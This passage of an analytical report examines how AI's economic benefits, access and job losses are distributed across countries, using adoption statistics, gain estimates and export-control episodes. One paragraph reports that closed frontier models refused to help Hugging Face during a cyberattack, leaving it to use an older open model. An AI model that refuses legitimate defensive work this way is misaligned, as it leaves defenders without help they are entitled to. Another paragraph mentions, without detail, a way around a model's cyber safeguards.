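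Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than having the new model find good answers by trial and error. However, distillation needs access to the stronger model and offers no obvious way to overtake it.

Observers disagree about how much of followers' progress comes from distillation. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models illicitly, and suggested it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the opposing view that Kimi K3 shows Chinese companies no longer simply copy. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model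 to lead a widely watched coding leaderboard. The disagreement matters for the mismatch claim because American companies could slow distillation by restricting who uses their models, but they can do little to stop a competent rival from working out the same ideas.

The lag has shortened over time, although no single test covers the whole period. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, found that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, more than a year after its release. They matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. But catching up still takes a lot of money. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. China can afford this even with much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Our latest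 work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Kenya can't afford to catch up. Imitation thus adds a few more producers, and people in most countries benefit from it only by buying what those producers sell or using what they give away.

### When being a few months behind matters

For many uses, being a few months behind the newest model hardly matters. If a tutoring program built on the newest model is worth $100 a year to a pupil, and one built on a model from six months earlier is worth $96, a school that always uses the older one loses 4% of the benefit. Gaps this small are plausible for ordinary conversation. According to Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026), Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, and DeepSeek's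 had 1,424. With chess-style ratings, a gap of 79 points means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two models were equally good.

Other benefits are positional, meaning they depend on having better AI than a rival. Security is the clearest case. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws. A frontier model can find 60 of them, and an open model can find 40 of those 60. If the hospital fixes the 40 it finds with the open model, an attacker with the frontier model can still find the other 20. Six months later, the hospital's model can find those 20 too, but the attacker's newer model can find 15 more. The hospital remains exposed to attackers with the newest models, even though it keeps getting safer against those with older ones.

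The lag in the example is realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports that they were about four months behind frontier models on the short tasks and seven months behind on the simulated attacks. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it ran fewer simulations. However, a frontier model is useful to defenders only if its safeguards allow it to help. When the AI platform Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, their safeguards made them refuse, so it used GLM, an older Chinese open model with fewer restrictions.

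In science, a laboratory that gets a good model a few months after its rival can lose everything it was competing for. Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same drug, and each needs six months of work with a sufficiently good model. The first gets that model in January and files a patent in July. The second gets an equally good one in May, finishes in November, and receives nothing. Patients in the second laboratory's country can still take the drug, although they pay the patent holder's price. The patent income and the credit are positional, since they depend on finishing first, but the drug helps a patient just as much wherever it was discovered.

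Export markets work in a similar way. For example, a firm in Manila and a firm in Texas might both have charged $120,000 for the same software project. The newest agents let the Texan firm charge $80,000. Agents from a few months earlier let the Manila firm charge $90,000, so it loses the contract even though its price has fallen by a quarter. If lower wages let it charge $70,000 instead, it wins despite its older AI. The lag therefore matters only when it adds more to the firm's costs than lower wages save. As agents do more of the work, the wage advantage shrinks and the lag matters more.

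State A's share of the total benefit depends heavily on how much of it is positional. Suppose A gets 30% of the ordinary benefits, because many of the users live elsewhere, and 80% of the positional ones. If *p* is the positional fraction of all benefits, A's share is 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*, or 0.3 + 0.5*p*. That comes to 30% when *p* is 0, 45% when *p* is 0.3, and 60%, as in the original example, when *p* is 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that two people could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the mismatch claim from the same open models if one thinks mostly of tutoring and translation and the other mostly of cyber defense.

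Unlike in these examples, people abroad usually don't have to use older models. The firm in Manila can normally buy the same frontier model as its Texan rival, and the only obstacle is the price. The firm is much worse off if someone stops it from buying the model.

### What can cut off access

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials acted after hearing of a way around the safeguards on the models' cybersecurity abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it briefly switched both models off for everyone.

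Two weeks later, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved its use by American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign hospitals and power companies had to wait. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, though according to RANE (2026) the company would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model.

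Few users can have lost much in under three weeks, especially since Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available (Fortune, 2026). The precedent matters more. Mayer Brown calls it novel for the department to treat remote access to a model as an export, and points to three of the department's own advisory opinions that imply the opposite. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If courts accept the department's reading, the government could restrict foreign access to any frontier model it considers dangerous, and a foreign company that builds its business on such a model now has to plan for that.

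Selective release doesn't require a government order. On June 26, another American developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Withholding a model also stops developers who are behind from distilling it, so a long delay for foreign users could make open models fall further behind too.

Restrictions on chips work more slowly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Exporters already needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the bureau can add more. A data center anywhere may also need a license if it provides large amounts of computing power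 to Chinese companies. This can apply to chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Chips can still enter Malaysia under a license, and people there can still use AI that runs elsewhere. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia by reporting the shipment, while a Malaysian competitor needs a license. Malaysian users may notice little difference, but more of the income from hosting AI will go to American firms. The rule could also slow the Chinese developers who publish most of the best open models, if they rely on chips rented abroad.

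Those developers could also choose to stop publishing their models. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open models, has kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot set stricter license terms for Kimi K3 than for its predecessor. Alibaba lets anyone use a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max but limits commercial use of the full 2.4-trillion-parameter version. RedMonk found that publishers are taking longer to release parameters after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Developing a model is expensive and giving it away brings in no direct revenue, so more developers may follow Meta.

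Nobody can withdraw models that people have already downloaded. If every publisher stopped releasing open models today, the downloaded ones would keep their abilities, and users could go on improving them. But they would fall further behind frontier models, with a four-month lag growing to about sixteen months after a year. A translator could tolerate that delay, but it would probably be ruinous for a security team.

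A country also needs somewhere to run the models, and one without advanced chips has to rent them from abroad, as Irwin and colleagues note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. A health ministry that runs Kimi K3 on rented American servers still depends on the servers' owner and the government that regulates that owner, though no longer on the model's developer. If it lost the servers, it could run a small model on its own machines. That model could probably still translate leaflets and answer patients' simpler questions, but it would be much worse than Kimi K3 at finding flaws in the ministry's software.

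## Who uses AI and what countries gain from it

Benefiting from AI has three stages: access, use and gain. People have access if they could use AI whenever they wanted to. Even if the model is free, this requires electricity, a device, a connection and a model that works in their language. Use is whether they actually use it, and gain is what they get from it, such as saved time, higher income or better schooling. Countries with fairly similar access can differ widely in gain, and the figures people quote for and against the claim that AI's benefits and risks fall on different people often measure different stages.

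### Three ways to count the same users

The most widely quoted figures on AI use are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South for the second half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, a Colombian news report on Microsoft's latest figures.

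| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the divide is widening because the gap in percentage points between the North and the South has grown with each measurement. But the ratio between the two has barely changed. Over the four periods, the share of people using AI rose by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so in relative terms use in the South is growing almost as fast, from a lower base.

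UNDP counts AI users instead and finds that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries, which is consistent with Microsoft's figures. Microsoft's world average of 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 fits its regional averages only if about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. The South then has about 80% of working-age people and, at 15.4% use, about 69% of the users.

The gap in percentage points measures how many more people in every hundred are missing out, and it is growing. The ratio measures relative standing and has changed little. The head count is the closest to benefit capture, which is also a share of a total, and it makes the mismatch claim look badly overstated. But it would equal the South's share of the benefits only if every user gained the same amount, and even then the South would have 69% of the benefits for 80% of the people.

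The South could still catch up even though the gap in percentage points is growing. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them. If the South followed the North's path a few years later, the gap would widen while adoption in the North was rising quickly and close afterwards. At its latest pace of 0.8 percentage points a quarter, the South would need about two more years to reach the 22.9% that the North had in the first half of 2025, which puts it roughly three years behind. That lag is much longer than the few months between open models and the frontier.

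### The leading builder ranks 21st in use

The United States builds most of the best models, but only 33.0% of its working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026. That placed it 21st of the 147 economies Microsoft ranks. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore, Ireland, France and Norway. ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* quotes Microsoft as saying that most productivity gains will probably come from routine uses of AI, and that having frontier models doesn't automatically lead to broad use. Microsoft said Britain, which ranks eighth, can benefit without leading in building models.

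Norwegians are about one and a half times as likely to use AI as Americans. This counts against premise 1 of the mismatch claim, that AI-developing states capture most of the benefit. However, the countries with the highest rates of AI use are nearly all rich. Use differs much more clearly between rich and poor countries than between countries that build AI and those that don't, which fits UNDP's account of a gap in readiness better than the mismatch claim.

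Microsoft's measure is rough. The company takes data collected by its own software and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, an article on a Polish business site, reports that Microsoft counts anyone who visited one of 19 tracked AI tools as a user, whether they visited once or every day. Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, adds that Microsoft has no solid data for Russia, Iran and China, and that it is investing $15 billion in the top-ranked Emirates, an important partner.

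Microsoft's figure for the United States seems too low. It puts usage at 31.3% of the roughly 220 million Americans aged 15 to 64, or about 69 million people, but the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 115 million adult users in March 2026. The ranking could still be right if Microsoft undercounts other countries to the same degree.

The error for China matters more. Microsoft put Chinese use at 16.4% in the first quarter, but official Chinese statistics had already put it much higher. China has a little under a quarter of the South's working-age people, so if its true rate were 20 points higher, the South's average would rise from 15.4% to about 20%, and the gap with the North would shrink from 12.1 points to about 7.5. *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, reports that Microsoft's next edition will cover more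 services and should raise China's figure in particular. That correction would raise the South's average, but all of the increase would come from China, which develops AI, and use in Africa and South Asia would be as low as before.

### Power, connections, skills and language

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) sets AI use beside the things people need before they can use it.

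| Share of population | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Uses AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

If AI users all come from the people with digital skills, then 39% of that group use AI in the North and 32% in the South, a much smaller difference than the one between the two populations as a whole. If the South had the North's electricity, internet access and skills, and 32% of its people with digital skills still used AI, about 22% of its population would use AI, and the gap would be 5 points instead of 12. The calculation is crude because the figures come from different surveys and years, but it suggests that more than half of the gap in use comes from a gap in access that existed before AI.

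Cheaper models can't close the part of the gap between countries that comes from weak electricity, connectivity and skills. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in an AI economy. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists the same three problems and adds poor data, management and institutions, which limit what a country gains from AI even after people have access to it. The World Bank advises developing countries to adapt "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks in local languages, instead of trying to build frontier models.

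Language barriers are a more hopeful case, because they can fall without the country doing anything. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Better Korean was only part of the reason, since the government was also promoting AI and a craze for cartoon-style images brought in many first-time users. Use in Japan also grew quickly as models improved in Japanese. Both countries already had excellent networks. A model that became fluent in Yoruba would probably attract fewer new users at first, because many Yoruba speakers lack a reliable connection.

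Price matters most where people have an internet connection but no credit card. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Chinese companies promoted it there through partnerships with firms such as Huawei.

People in the South also seem to put AI to good use. Blu Radio reports that among users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, getting help with schoolwork is 32.3% more common in the South than worldwide, and learning new skills is 29.2% more common. Northern users use it more for shopping, advice and looking things up. The South's younger population explains some of this difference. A student who learns algebra from a chatbot may gain more than someone who uses it to shop, though a measure based on wages would not show either gain soon.

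### Putting a price on saved time

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) tried to measure the gains directly. They used samples of about a million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic collected in five weeks or months between January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task from an official American list of the tasks in each occupation, and Claude estimates how long the task would take with and without AI. In the last three samples, Anthropic also recorded the country each conversation came from.

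Their worked example is the task of modifying existing software.

1. This task made up 4.276% of classified conversations in February 2026.
2. Fan and Nguyen assume that people have 800 million conversations a week with all AI systems together, so 34.2 million of them concern this task.
3. The task takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, which saves 3.24 hours each time, or 110.8 million hours a week.
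4. At the American wage for such work, $50.89 an hour, the saved time is worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

The full calculation does this for every task in 86 countries, using each country's wages, and gives a total of $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of those countries' combined GDP.

Step 2 is the weakest. Fan and Nguyen start with an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users. They assume that half are active on a given day and have three conversations each, which gives about 200 million conversations a week. They then assume that Claude has 25% of the market for professional use and multiply by four. Other plausible assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The time estimates come from an AI model's ratings of its own usefulness, but using either end of their confidence intervals changes the total only to $2.5 trillion or $2.9 trillion.

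Saved time doesn't always become extra output. A clerk who finishes a report an hour early may do more work, go home, or lose her job, and the method assigns the same value to all three. It also leaves out what users pay for AI. Fan and Nguyen cite surveys of companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which most reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity so far. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of several percent of GDP unless workers are keeping much of the saved time for themselves.

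High-income countries receive 96% of the value of the saved time, whatever total is assumed. The saved time is worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries. These differences are much larger than the difference in AI use, where the North leads the South by a ratio of 1.8.

### How much of the difference comes from the method

Local wages explain part of the 96%. The 3.24 hours that AI saves on a software task are worth $165 at the American wage and $16 in a country where programmers earn $5 an hour. If both countries saved the same number of hours, the United States would appear to receive 91% of the gain. Many people would object to measuring the gain this way, since $16 may matter as much to the lower-paid programmer as $165 does to the American.

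The gain is 4.2% of GDP in rich countries and 0.1% in poor ones, mostly because AI saves so few hours in poor countries. Low wages explain little of the gap. Where wages are a tenth as high, GDP per person is usually much lower too, so the two differences largely cancel when the gain is measured as a share of GDP.

Relying on Claude data probably makes that gap look larger than it is. Fan and Nguyen apply the same 25% market share everywhere, so they assume that a country with 1% of Claude's conversations has 1% of all AI conversations. This greatly undercounts AI use in countries where most people use DeepSeek or the free version of ChatGPT. If Claude's true share in low-income countries were 5%, their gain would be five times as high, or 0.5% of GDP, which is still only an eighth of the figure for high-income countries. The study also leaves out China, the second AI-developing state, because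 Claude isn't available there.

Anthropic's privacy rules also bias the estimates. Anthropic hides a task in a country's data when too few conversations there concern it. This is a large part of why 29.4% of conversations have no task in the country data, compared with 2.7% in the worldwide data. A country with few Claude users loses many of its rarer tasks, and the hidden conversations add nothing to its estimated gain.

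Despite these problems, the figures allow a rough estimate of *u*, the share of users' gains that stays in the builders' home state. The American economy makes up about half of the GDP of the high-income countries in the sample. If American gains are average for that group, the United States receives about 48% of the total. If China is added and gains as much relative to GDP as rich countries do, the American share falls to about 37%. The United States has only about 7% of users, since it has about 4% of the world's working-age people and they use AI at nearly twice the average rate.

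If producers keep 10% of AI's value, as guessed earlier, these shares imply that the US gets 53%, 43% or 16% of all benefits. The 16% figure would remove most of the mismatch, but it is right only if a brief chat in Lagos is worth as much as an American lawyer's full day of AI-assisted work, so the true figure is probably much closer to the first two.

### Who gains inside each country

Fan and Nguyen also ask whether the time AI saves goes to well-paid or badly paid occupations. Their concentration index is 0 when the gains favor neither, and approaches 1 when a small group in the best-paid occupations gets them all. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. They conclude that AI benefits a small group of professionals in most poor countries, while its gains spread more broadly in rich ones.

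The index exaggerates this contrast. If one occupation receives all the saved time, the index is 2*R* − 1, where *R* is the position of the middle of that occupation when a country's workers are ranked from the lowest-paid occupation (0) to the highest (1). American professionals are 23% of workers, and the middle of their group is at about 0.77. If they received all the saved time, the index would be 0.53, only slightly above the actual 0.49, which reflects the 84% they receive. Tanzanian professionals are fewer than 5% of workers, so if they are also the best paid, the index would exceed 0.95 if they received all the saved time.

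The difference between 0.49 and 0.98 therefore mostly reflects how many professionals each country has. AI helps much the same kinds of workers in both countries, but Tanzania has few of them and many farmers, whom chatbots currently help very little. Hidden tasks may also inflate the index in countries with few users. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow over time, every conversation with a known task fell into one group of occupations.

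The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. It fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because models have more information about laws, school courses and business practices documented in English. The difference is only about 0.004 every three months. At that rate, it would take some 30 years to close a gap as wide as the one between Tanzania and the United States.

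### What a country gains when others adopt AI

People can benefit from AI without using it. For example, a Mexican factory may pay less for American design software because AI made the software cheaper to write. *AI Meets Trade* (2026), by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, estimates how large such gains might be over ten years. It covers the members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the G20, a group of large economies. Most of the researchers work at the OECD.

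They first estimate how much AI raises productivity in each industry. They multiply the gain when AI helps with a task, which they set at 30%, by the share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with and by the increase in the share of firms using it. To illustrate with invented figures for the last two, if AI can help with half the tasks in banking and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 30% × 50% × 40%, or 6%. In farming, where AI might help with a tenth of the tasks, the same rise in adoption gives 1.2%. They then put these gains into a model of world trade and let prices and sales adjust.

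When AI cuts costs in one country, its trading partners gain from cheaper imports but lose income as their exporters face cheaper rivals. A Mexican factory pays less for imported software, but a Mexican accounting firm that serves foreign clients has to lower its prices or lose those clients.

In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top, while Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Cheaper imports provide up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern European members, and more than half in Latin American ones.

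Filippucci and colleagues then use the model again to estimate what would happen to each country if it alone adopted no AI. The typical OECD country would gain only about 0.03 percentage points a year, because its exporters would lose almost as much as its consumers would save. After ten years, a household with an income of $40,000 would be about $120 a year better off. Exporters' losses would be especially large in Britain, which sells financial services, and Israel, which sells computer services. They would also be large in Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia, which sell oil and minerals that buyers can easily get elsewhere.

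No real country will have zero adoption, so 0.03 points is a lower bound. It still rules out one argument against the mismatch claim, that countries with little AI of their own will do well simply by buying from those that have it.

Trade might help in a third way if companies learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers. Filippucci and colleagues model this by raising a country's adoption in proportion to how much it imports from countries that use AI more. If the learning is as strong as earlier research found for patents, it adds little to the gains. If it is about six times stronger, Mexico's gain triples and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40% to 90%, but the ranking of countries hardly changes. Nobody has measured learning that strong, and the researchers chose the number so that Latin American adoption would grow about as fast as in the European countries that gain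 least.

Domestic use makes a much larger difference. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, AI would raise productivity in the countries that gain least by about 0.7 points a year instead of 0.1. These gains don't depend on building models. The OECD model excludes AI companies' profits, and the United States still ranks near the top because its firms adopt AI quickly and its economy has a lot of finance, software and professional services. Its 21st place in Microsoft's ranking doesn't contradict this, since Microsoft counts individuals and the OECD model uses estimates of AI use by businesses.

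### Two forecasts compared

The IMF simulation by Cerutti and colleagues found a smaller gap, with the United States gaining twice as much as low-income countries. In the OECD model's central scenario, growth of 0.95 percentage points a year adds up to about 10% over a decade, while growth of 0.1 points adds up to about 1%, a tenfold difference.

The results differ partly because Cerutti and colleagues average over whole regions, which hides the extremes, while the OECD compares the single country that gains most with the one that gains least. The OECD also publishes no model results for low-income countries, so its ratio of ten is between countries such as Switzerland and Mexico. Its figures for Latin American adoption come from a statistical prediction instead of surveys, which makes the bottom of the range particularly uncertain.

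China's estimated gain depends on similar guesses. Cerutti and colleagues estimate a smaller gain for China than for the European Union. Filippucci and colleagues, who assume high Chinese adoption, estimate gains of 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year for China and India across their scenarios, close to the American range of 0.4 to 1.2.

Both studies project that every region or country they cover will gain, and that richer countries will gain more, both in percentage terms and in money.

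### Faster arrival, wider differences in use

Older technologies followed a similar pattern. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) studied how technologies spread between countries over the past two centuries. New technologies reached poor countries with less delay over time, but the gap grew in how intensively rich and poor countries used a technology once both had it.

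If one country has 50 telephones per 100 people and another has two, the telephone has reached both, but most of its benefits have gone to the first. Early figures for AI show a similar pattern. Open models reach everyone with an internet connection within months of the frontier, but the rate of use in the Global North is 1.8 times that in the Global South, and the value of saved time relative to GDP is seven times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. People who argue that the mismatch between benefits and risks is overstated tend to cite how quickly AI arrives, while UNDP's warnings are mostly about how much it is used, so both can be right.

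A country can also lag behind another for years in how intensively it uses a technology, even when both have equal access to it. Filippucci and colleagues note that computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, and much less in Europe. European companies could buy the same machines and software, but many of them, especially in services such as retail, were slower to change how they worked.

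## Where job losses from AI fall

Countries that use AI heavily gain the most from it, but their workers are also the first whose jobs it can take over. Another argument that the mismatch claim is overstated starts from this point. Generative AI mostly does desk work, such as writing, bookkeeping and answering customers, and a larger share of workers in rich countries have desk jobs. By this reasoning, rich countries, including the states that build AI, would bear most of the disruption to work, which would bring their share of the harm closer to their share of the benefits.

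The main evidence comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) and the accompanying press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

| Share of jobs that generative AI could | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Make more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% |

A job in a rich country is about three times as likely to be automatable as a job in a poorer country, but only slightly more likely to be one that AI could improve. At face value, these figures mean that poorer countries face much less risk of automation and have nearly as much to gain from AI.

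The gains may arrive later than the losses, though. For example, a bank clerk in Dhaka could lose her job to AI before a village nurse can get online to use it. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) describes a background study for the World Bank's report, which covered 135 countries. According to Dawn, people in developing countries with automatable jobs often already have a good internet connection, while many of those whose work AI could improve do not.

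Who bears the risk also depends on how many workers each group of countries has. About a fifth of working-age people live in rich countries, so roughly 200 of every 1,000 workers in the world are there, and about 28 of those 200 have automatable jobs. Of the other 800, 36 do. Rich countries therefore have about 44% of the world's automatable jobs. That is more than twice their share of workers, but most automatable jobs are still in other countries.

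### What an exposure score measures

Researchers who estimate exposure treat each occupation as a list of tasks. They ask experts or an AI model how well AI could do each task, combine the answers into a score for the occupation, and count how many people in each country work in it.

Suppose a payroll clerk has five tasks, and raters score how automatable each one is. They give entering hours 0.9, calculating pay 0.8, answering routine emails 0.7, settling disputes 0.3 and meeting new employees 0.1, for an average of 0.56. Researchers would count her as at risk if they call every job above 0.5 automatable, but as someone AI would help if they set the cutoff at 0.6.

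Studies measure exposure to AI in different ways. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could do a task as well as a person in less than half the time. Gmyrek and colleagues, whose later work the World Bank's percentages draw on, built a worldwide index starting from Polish data on the tasks in each occupation. A secretary in Malawi may handle far more paper than one in Warsaw, so an index like this could overstate exposure in poor countries. The World Bank compared six versions of such exposure scores and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. The scores agree fairly closely, but they share most of their design, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them predicts job losses.

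Estimates of which jobs are exposed to AI aren't meant as forecasts of job losses. A company may not adopt AI, or may adopt it and give its payroll clerk more disputes to settle. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy enough more of it to keep everyone employed. AI also creates occupations that no existing list of tasks includes.

Lists of exposed jobs can also go out of date by leaving out work that AI later learns to do. In one World Bank scenario, AI learns routine manual work, and more than half of all employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by 2035, including many factory and farm jobs. That would greatly weaken the argument that relies on AI mainly affecting desk work.

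For now, job advertisements fit the expected pattern. Huang and colleagues, whose results the World Bank reports, tracked advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for jobs that AI could easily do fell clearly in high-income countries. The fall elsewhere was much smaller and not statistically significant. But advertisements are an imperfect measure in poorer countries, where many people find work without them.

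### American workers so far

The United States builds AI, uses it widely in business and publishes good employment data, so large job losses from AI should appear there early. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The fall is less encouraging because 178,000 people left the workforce that month. Still, The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in over 57 years.

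Some employers blame AI for layoffs. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 75,321 job cuts that American employers announced in November. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of these, compared with 1,265 in October and 38,579 in May, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Adding November's figures to the ten-month totals in Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) gives 692,510 announced cuts in 2026, of which employers attributed 142,393, or about a fifth, to AI.

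The swings from month to month suggest that a few large announcements dominate the count. The count may be too high, because investors would probably rather hear about AI than about weak sales, or too low, because a company that stops hiring has nothing to announce.

The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and found a smaller effect. Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Among firms that don't use AI, 12% had cut staff. Only a third of the AI users that cut staff said AI played any role, Infobae reports. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so the comparison can't rule out that AI leads to job losses.

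IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports the investment bank's estimate that AI reduces American job growth by about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaces people and adds about 9,000 where it assists them. The net reduction of 16,000 a month comes to 192,000 a year, or a little over 0.1% of American jobs. At that pace, eliminating 14.2% of jobs would take more than a century. The pace could increase, and the economist Daron Acemoglu expects net losses of less than 2% to 4% over the next five years.

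Building data centers has offset some of the job losses from AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that related construction work has added 319,000 American jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. Much of this benefit goes to the states that host AI hardware, and it does little for an unemployed graphic designer.

Young people have fared worse than workers overall. The gap in unemployment between entry-level and experienced American workers is 0.6 percentage points wider than in the years before the pandemic. In the OECD survey, 47% of employers who said AI played a role in their staff cuts reported that inexperienced workers suffered more, while 9% reported that experienced workers did. AI is only one possible cause. The Reuters report in The Straits Times also mentions uncertainty over the war with Iran as a reason for companies not to fill vacancies.

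The clearest sign of damage in a single industry is in American call centers, where employment is 39% below its trend. Some of those jobs may have moved abroad instead of disappearing, in which case the Philippines would have gained them. But if AI is the main cause, Filipino call centers that do the same work would probably see similar losses.

### Workers who lose and owners who gain

Suppose an American insurer replaces 100 claims clerks, each paid $50,000 a year, with an AI system that costs $1 million a year. The clerks lose $5 million in wages. The insurer saves $4 million and the AI company receives $1 million. If all the owners are American and the AI company's costs are small, the country's income doesn't change.

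The clerks then look for other work. Goldman Sachs found that people displaced from technology-disrupted jobs take about a month longer to find a new one and lose over 3% of their real earnings, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* (2026). If all 100 clerks find jobs at 3% less pay, they earn $4.85 million a year in total. Compared with the start, the clerks are $150,000 a year worse off and the United States is $4.85 million a year better off.

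The layoffs therefore both harm workers and enrich their country. Anyone who counts the clerks' losses in America's share of the harm must also count the savings in its share of the benefits, and the ratio between the two could easily rise. If competition forces the insurer to cut its premiums, part of the $4 million goes to its American customers, and most of the money still stays in the country.

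A government could tax the winners to compensate the clerks, but automation can reduce the revenue available to do so. The World Bank notes that American businesses pay less than 5% in tax on automation equipment or software, while taxes on employing people to do the same work have averaged 25% over four decades. At those rates, the clerks' $5 million in wages would bring in $1.25 million, while $1 million of software would bring in less than $50,000. Taxes on the insurer's higher profits, and on the clerks' wages once they find work, would recover some of the difference.

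American workers' share of national income was shrinking before AI could have had much effect. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, while profit margins reached a record. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind this largely predate the AI boom. Evidence from Europe suggests that AI could add to the trend. The World Bank cites an estimate that each doubling of AI innovation in a region could reduce workers' share of income by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52%.

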